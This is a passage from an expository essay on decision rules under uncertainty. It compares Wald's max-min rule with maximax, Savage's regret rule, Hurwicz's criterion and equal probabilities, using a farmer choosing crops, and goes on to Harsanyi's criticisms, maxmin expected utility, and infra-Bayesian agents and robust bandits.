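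In the simulations, the fastest plan took 293 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, and another took 294 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A second or two hardly matters in a five-minute inspection, so these times alone are a weak argument for the steadier plan, and collisions matter more. A risk-neutral planner sent the robot through a narrow gap between tanks, while the recommended route went around a large tank. The detour causes little delay, because the robot must slow down near the tanks but can speed up in open water.

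## Is it reasonable to treat nature as an opponent? Wald's rule and its critics

Max-min planning assumes the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, so any possible accident can determine which plan is chosen. Abraham Wald proposed this rule for decisions under uncertainty, most fully in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* recounts that he adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory, with nature as the other player.

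According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s favoured Wald's rule and its relatives. Critics then noticed that these rules often led to choices nobody would accept, and maximising expected utility became the dominant view.

### Four crops and four rules

Suppose a farmer has to choose one crop for the year and has no idea how likely dry, mild or wet weather is. The table shows the profits in thousands of euros.

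| Crop | Dry | Mild | Wet | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3.00 | 7 |
| Maize | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | **4.33** | 8 |
| Potatoes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 | **5** |
| Rice | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** | 3.33 | 9 |

Wald's rule picks sorghum, which has the best worst case. Its opposite, *maximax*, picks rice. The rule named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats the three kinds of weather as equally likely, picks maize.

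Leonard Savage proposed another rule in 1951. The farmer's *regret* is how much more the best crop for that year's weather would have earned. Sorghum in a wet year has a regret of 7, because it earns 3 and rice would have earned 10. Savage's rule picks the crop whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is potatoes. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

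Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, combined the worst and best cases. With a weight w between 0 and 1,

```
score  =  w · best outcome  +  (1−w) · worst outcome
```

At w = 0 this is Wald's rule, and at w = 1 it is maximax. The farmer plants sorghum if w is below 1/7, maize if it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and rice if it is higher. To find their own w, the farmer can ask what guaranteed profit would be as good as a crop that earns either 0 or 10. If the answer is 3, w is 0.3.

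### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared these rules by listing requirements that a sensible rule might satisfy. All the rules meet some basic requirements, such as preferring a crop that earns more in every kind of weather. But each rule violates at least one other requirement, and the four crops are enough to show how.

| Requirement | Violated by | What happens to the farmer |
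|---|---|---|
| A bonus that every option receives in the same state doesn't change the choice | Wald, Hurwicz | A subsidy of 2 in dry years, whatever the crop, raises the worst case of potatoes to 4. Wald's rule switches from sorghum to potatoes. |
| A new option doesn't change the order of the old ones | Savage | Without rice, maize has the smallest regret. Once rice is available, the rule picks potatoes. |
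| Splitting one state into two identical ones doesn't change the choice | Equal probabilities | If the farmer counts "wet and windy" and "wet and calm" separately, rice has the highest average. |
| A mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | Hurwicz | At w = 2/3, maize and rice both score 6.67, but half a field of each scores 4.33. |

The requirement about splitting states seems harmless, since the weather is the same however finely the farmer describes it. But it has a surprising consequence, which Hurwicz discovered and which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains in a simplified form. Take a crop that earns 2 in one state and 9 in another:

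```
(2, 9)     is as good as  (9, 2)        neither state is known to be likelier
(2, 9, 9)  is as good as  (9, 2, 2)     split the second state in two
(9, 2, 2)  is as good as  (2, 9, 2)     reorder the states

so (2, 9, 9)  is as good as  (2, 9, 2)
```

The last option is maize, so the farmer has to consider it no worse than an improved variety that also earns 9 in wet years. A crop that earns between 2 and 9 in wet years is at least as good as maize and no better than the improved variety. The farmer must therefore rank all three equally, which means that only the best and worst outcomes matter.

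Most people would prefer the improved maize, since it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can respect this preference, ignore how states are split and meet three other plausible conditions. He concludes that every plausible rule depends on how the states are divided, so this weakness is not specific to assigning equal probabilities. Wald's rule avoids the dependence only by ranking the two kinds of maize equally. The max-max planner had a similar fault in the blocks world, where it ranked plans C and D equally.

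### Three farmers who plant sorghum

A farmer might follow Wald's rule for quite different reasons.

A *risk-averse* farmer knows the three kinds of weather are equally likely but dislikes uncertainty. With exponential utility, this farmer plants maize if the aversion is weak, potatoes if it is stronger, and sorghum if θ is above about 0.88 per thousand euros. A *suspicious* farmer believes the weather will be the worst possible for whichever crop is planted, and so expects 2 from maize and 3 from sorghum. A *newcomer* has no information about the local climate and wants a profit that doesn't depend on a guess.

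All three plant sorghum, so a neighbour can't tell from the crop which is which. A farmer who cares only about the average would also plant sorghum if they gave dry weather a probability above 71 percent and divided the rest equally. In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle (2020) points out that for almost any worst-case decision, one can work backwards to probabilities that would justify it, and asks what basis there could be for those probabilities.

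But the farmers should react differently to new evidence. Suppose they all receive thirty years of records showing ten years of each kind of weather and no connection between the weather and the crops people planted.

The risk-averse farmer learns nothing new and keeps planting sorghum. If the aversion is extreme, even quite different frequencies would not change that choice, but proof that dry years are impossible would, since potatoes would then earn at least 4. The suspicious farmer has to give up the belief that nature is hostile, because a hostile nature would have sent dry or wet weather whenever people planted maize, and it did not. The newcomer now has the missing probabilities and can plant maize.

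A bet on a fair coin that is favourable on average would also help distinguish them. The risk-averse farmer may refuse it, while the newcomer has no reason to, because the odds are known. The suspicious farmer might accept after checking the coin.

Koenig and Simmons's remark that the extremely risk-averse agent is wrong about nature therefore applies only to the suspicious farmer. Planners for nondeterministic domains are usually in the newcomer's position.

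### An opponent with nothing to gain

The most obvious objection to Wald's rule is that nature gains nothing when the agent loses. LaValle gives the example of a friend who offers you either one euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros, with a small chance that the cheque is worthless because the friend's account is short of money. Under Wald's rule, you should take the euro. That would be the right choice if the friend were trying to cheat you, but it is absurd if the friend is rich and reliable, and the rule has no way to take this information into account.

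The objection is decisive against the suspicious farmer's reasoning. It doesn't apply to the other two, who never assumed that nature was hostile, or to the robot lost in a maze, whose worst case is an inconvenient starting position. Sometimes planners also face a real opponent, such as an attacker trying to take over a power grid.

But the objection removes one argument for the rule. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, cautious play is also the most profitable reply to a cautious opponent, so each player's caution gives the other a reason to be cautious. Nature doesn't respond to a player's choices, so this argument doesn't apply to it. A farmer who plants sorghum is still guaranteed 3,000 euros, but can't claim that another crop would have earned less.

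### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's best-known objection is that Wald's rule ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so you would have to fly. Dying in a plane crash is worse than the worst outcome of the New York job, a dull life, so under Wald's rule you should stay, however safe the flight is and however much you want the better job.

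Under expected utility, by contrast, if the chance of a crash were one in ten million, you should fly unless the difference in utility between the dull job and death were about ten million times the difference between the Chicago job and the dull job. Harsanyi calls it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely it is. He adds that anyone who took Wald's rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

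The example works only if your chance of dying in New York is zero, which Harsanyi assumes in passing. Otherwise death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and Wald's rule ranks them equally. It also ranks crossing the street and staying home equally, since people die at home too. With a realistic list of outcomes, the rule often recommends nothing, as in the grid where every action could lead to a trap. Failing to choose between the jobs is a different fault from choosing the wrong one, but it is hardly better.

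The objection works against extreme risk aversion but not against risk aversion in general, because at any finite θ a sufficiently unlikely crash doesn't keep the agent in New York. For the newcomer, the example is not quite a fair test, because airlines have excellent accident statistics and someone who ignores them is not in a state of ignorance.

Harsanyi also claims that Wald's rule gives reasonable advice only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with expected utility. The newcomer would need probabilities to check this. Harsanyi's side replies that a rational person can always form subjective probabilities. But if the newcomer has no evidence, equal probabilities are the natural choice, and these depend on how someone divides the weather into cases.

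### Which outcomes belong on the list

Max-min planning doesn't need probabilities, but it needs a complete list of possible outcomes. LaValle shows how hard it is to make such a list with the example of a robot that measures its distance to a wall by sonar. The manufacturer may specify a maximum error, and the robot can plan with that. But occasionally the sensor misses the echo and reports an infinite distance, or a reflection causes a huge error. If the designer includes these errors, the worst-case planner may treat the sensor as useless and ignore all its readings. If the designer leaves them out, the planner can move the robot, but its guarantee doesn't cover them.

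A probabilistic planner can include the huge errors and give them very small probabilities. The max-min planner treats each outcome as either possible or impossible, and reclassifying a rare outcome can reverse its decision. Suppose the sorghum farmer learns of a fungus that destroys sorghum about once a century but leaves maize and potatoes alone. Sorghum's worst case falls from 3 to 0, and the farmer switches to one of the other two crops.

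Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, makes the related complaint that in security policy, assuming the worst can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Flights through volcanic ash could crash, but if airlines cancel them, organs won't arrive in time for transplants.

Part of this complaint is about people who consider the worst case of only one option. Wald's rule compares the worst cases of all options. But that doesn't settle the argument about the power plant, because whichever side imagines the worse disaster wins, and neither side has to say how likely its disaster is.

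Some engineers can limit the list of outcomes for reasons other than convenience. The lost robot's map determines which positions it could be in, and parti-game's adversary can use only outcomes that the robot has already observed.

### The same objections to optimism

Maximax also gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes. The farmer who follows it plants rice even if only one year in a million is wet. In Harsanyi's example, someone who follows maximax sensibly takes the Chicago job, but would still take it if nine planes in ten crashed. They would also spend their family's savings on a lottery ticket.

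Maximax depends just as much on which outcomes are listed. A rumour that a collector might pay 100,000 euros for an unusual potato would make the farmer switch from rice to potatoes. The rumour wouldn't change the choice under Wald's rule, just as the fungus doesn't change it under maximax.

There are two differences, though. The first is that optimism about a fact tends to produce the evidence that corrects it, as with the robot crossing unfamiliar ground, provided the agent survives the mistake, while pessimism tends to keep that evidence from appearing. A farmer who plants potatoes for an imaginary collector soon notices that nobody comes, but one who avoids sorghum because of an imaginary fungus never finds out that the fungus doesn't exist.

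The worst case is also more useful to the newcomer than the best case. If the list is complete, sorghum will earn at least 3, and a family can plan its budget around that. Knowing only that rice won't earn more than 10 is of little use to anyone who has to live on the result. The demand for a guarantee is the best defence of Wald's rule, so maximax has no real counterpart to that defence. The case for maximax depends on special circumstances, such as a contest in which only first place counts.

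### The worst of several probabilities

So far, the newcomer has either known the probabilities exactly or known nothing about them. Most people are somewhere in between. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) begins with two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one urn, but you know nothing more about the other.

Suppose half the balls in the known urn are black and half are white, and you win 100 euros if you draw the right colour. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because you would have to think that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are black to prefer the known urn when black wins, and that fewer than half are white to prefer it when white wins.

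Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989) can explain it. Their agent has a set P of probability distributions, calculates the expected utility under each, and judges an option by the lowest:

```
value of an option  =  min_{p in P}  Σ_s  p(s) · u(outcome in state s)
```

If you think the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, and we treat utility as equal to money, a bet on either colour is worth 30 euros in the worst case, compared with 50 for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, so an agent can follow it without any opinion about nature's motives.

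Robust planners apply the same formula at every step, and here too the extremes are Wald's rule and expected utility. The important addition to Wald's rule is that an agent can narrow the set as it learns. Suppose the farmer finds out that mild weather has a probability of at least q. The lowest average profit from maize is then

```
9q + 2(1−q)  =  2 + 7q
```

which is higher than sorghum's 3 if q is above 1/7. A few decades of records could easily establish that, even if they couldn't show whether the true figure was 25 or 40 percent.

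This answers Harsanyi's objection. If accident statistics put the chance of a crash between one in twenty million and one in five million, the agent uses one in five million and almost certainly takes the flight. The sonar robot's designer can include missed echoes and assume they affect at most one reading in a hundred.

The problem of the list becomes less severe but doesn't go away. Someone still has to choose the limits of the set, and a wrong limit can still invalidate the guarantee. But a small change in a limit changes an option's value only slightly, whereas adding one rare outcome to Wald's list can change it by any amount.

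### Murphy

A set of probabilities still has to contain the true one for the guarantee to hold. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that can't describe their world completely. Standard learning theory often assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right, which can't be true if the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents at least as complex.

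Their solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (2020) gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn this pattern without knowing anything about the remaining bits. The hypothesis is the set of all environments that fit the pattern, and "Murphy" is the name for whatever picks the worst of them. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility against Murphy.

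An agent can plan against Murphy without believing that the world is hostile. Diffractor notes that the agent's worst-case value is only a lower bound, and that it will do better if it doesn't face a real adversary. The agent has the same reason for caution as a newcomer, since it will never fully know its environment.

Much of the theory deals with a problem that arises when the agent receives new information. In Diffractor's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

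| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" |
| Reverse heads | 0.5 whatever the agent says | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

After tails, the agent should clearly say "tails". The question is what to say after heads. Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

```
                          Copy               Reverse heads        worst
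say "heads" on heads      0.5 + 0.5 = 1      0.25 + 0   = 0.25    0.25
say "tails" on heads      0.5 + 0   = 0.5    0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75    0.5
```

So the agent should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

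An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering what it would have earned, on average, if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. If it adds these amounts to the values after heads, it gets the same table as before the toss and says "tails". The agent therefore stores an extra number b for each environment in its set, which is the value of the possibilities that observation has ruled out. It evaluates a reward function f in that environment as λ·E[f] + b, where λ is a weight. With ordinary probabilities, b doesn't affect the choice because it is the same whatever the agent does next. Here it matters because it can change which environment is worst.

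### What an infra-Bayesian agent gains and loses

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change unpredictably every round. The agent always picks the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has paid more for a long time, because past payouts don't show what the probabilities will be in the next round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent treating all permitted probabilities as equally likely also picks the second machine.

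In a more revealing test, one arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent must learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the 70 percent arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The ordinary Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, which may be badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows the results for agents that always take the action they currently consider best. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

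| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations and much better than one with the wrong ones. In mostly safe worlds, though, its regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each use of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to its regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means it used that arm 99 times.

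The comparison would have been closer if the Bayesian agent had started with a less extreme prior. The published losses imply that using the trapped arm loses about 9.6 per round in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever it considered a risky world more than 4 percent likely. So the test shows that worst-case planning protects against a confident mistake about the probability, but not that an agent needs worst-case planning to avoid the trap, since a prior of even odds would probably have been enough.

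The agent can also deal with a nature that reacts to its plans without being hostile. In *Newcomb's problem*, an open box contains 1 dollar, and a closed box contains 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, the closed box is empty. The agent follows the best policy, taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. This result doesn't depend on pessimism, because the agent knew the predictor's accuracy and all the rewards.

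### Learning what Murphy may do

The agent in the test with the two slot machines knew the limits on Murphy from the start, but an agent in a new environment has to learn them. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) formalizes this problem, now called *robust bandits*. The learner knows a list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks a probability distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the outcome is drawn at random from that distribution.

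The agent's regret is the gap between its total reward and the most it could have *guaranteed* if it had known the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This is a modest standard, since a perfectly informed agent might get far more. Kosoy proved that for a large class of problems, regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so the average regret per round becomes very small. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with a small number of states.

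Neither result included a learner guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found one for the special case where the reward and the limits on the adversary are linear and the arms and outcomes each fill a ball. They first proved a regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, which would be 10,000 over a million rounds. The language model GPT 6 Astra, working from their notes, then improved this to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

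Their simpler learner keeps an estimate of the set of average outcomes the adversary can cause, which starts out very small. It plays the arm with the best worst case within the set for a while, and if the average result falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include that result. It is therefore optimistic about the adversary's capabilities but pessimistic about how the adversary will use them. Like parti-game, it guards only against what it has evidence for, but it averages many rounds before it reacts, so one unlucky outcome has little effect.

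The learner still needs a true hypothesis on its list. That hypothesis can leave much of the world undescribed, but if the only true one is that anything can happen, the guarantee is no stronger than Wald's. Richer hypotheses can also be too hard to compute with. Kosoy and Pathak show that if the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding the arm with the best guarantee is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows exactly what Murphy may do.
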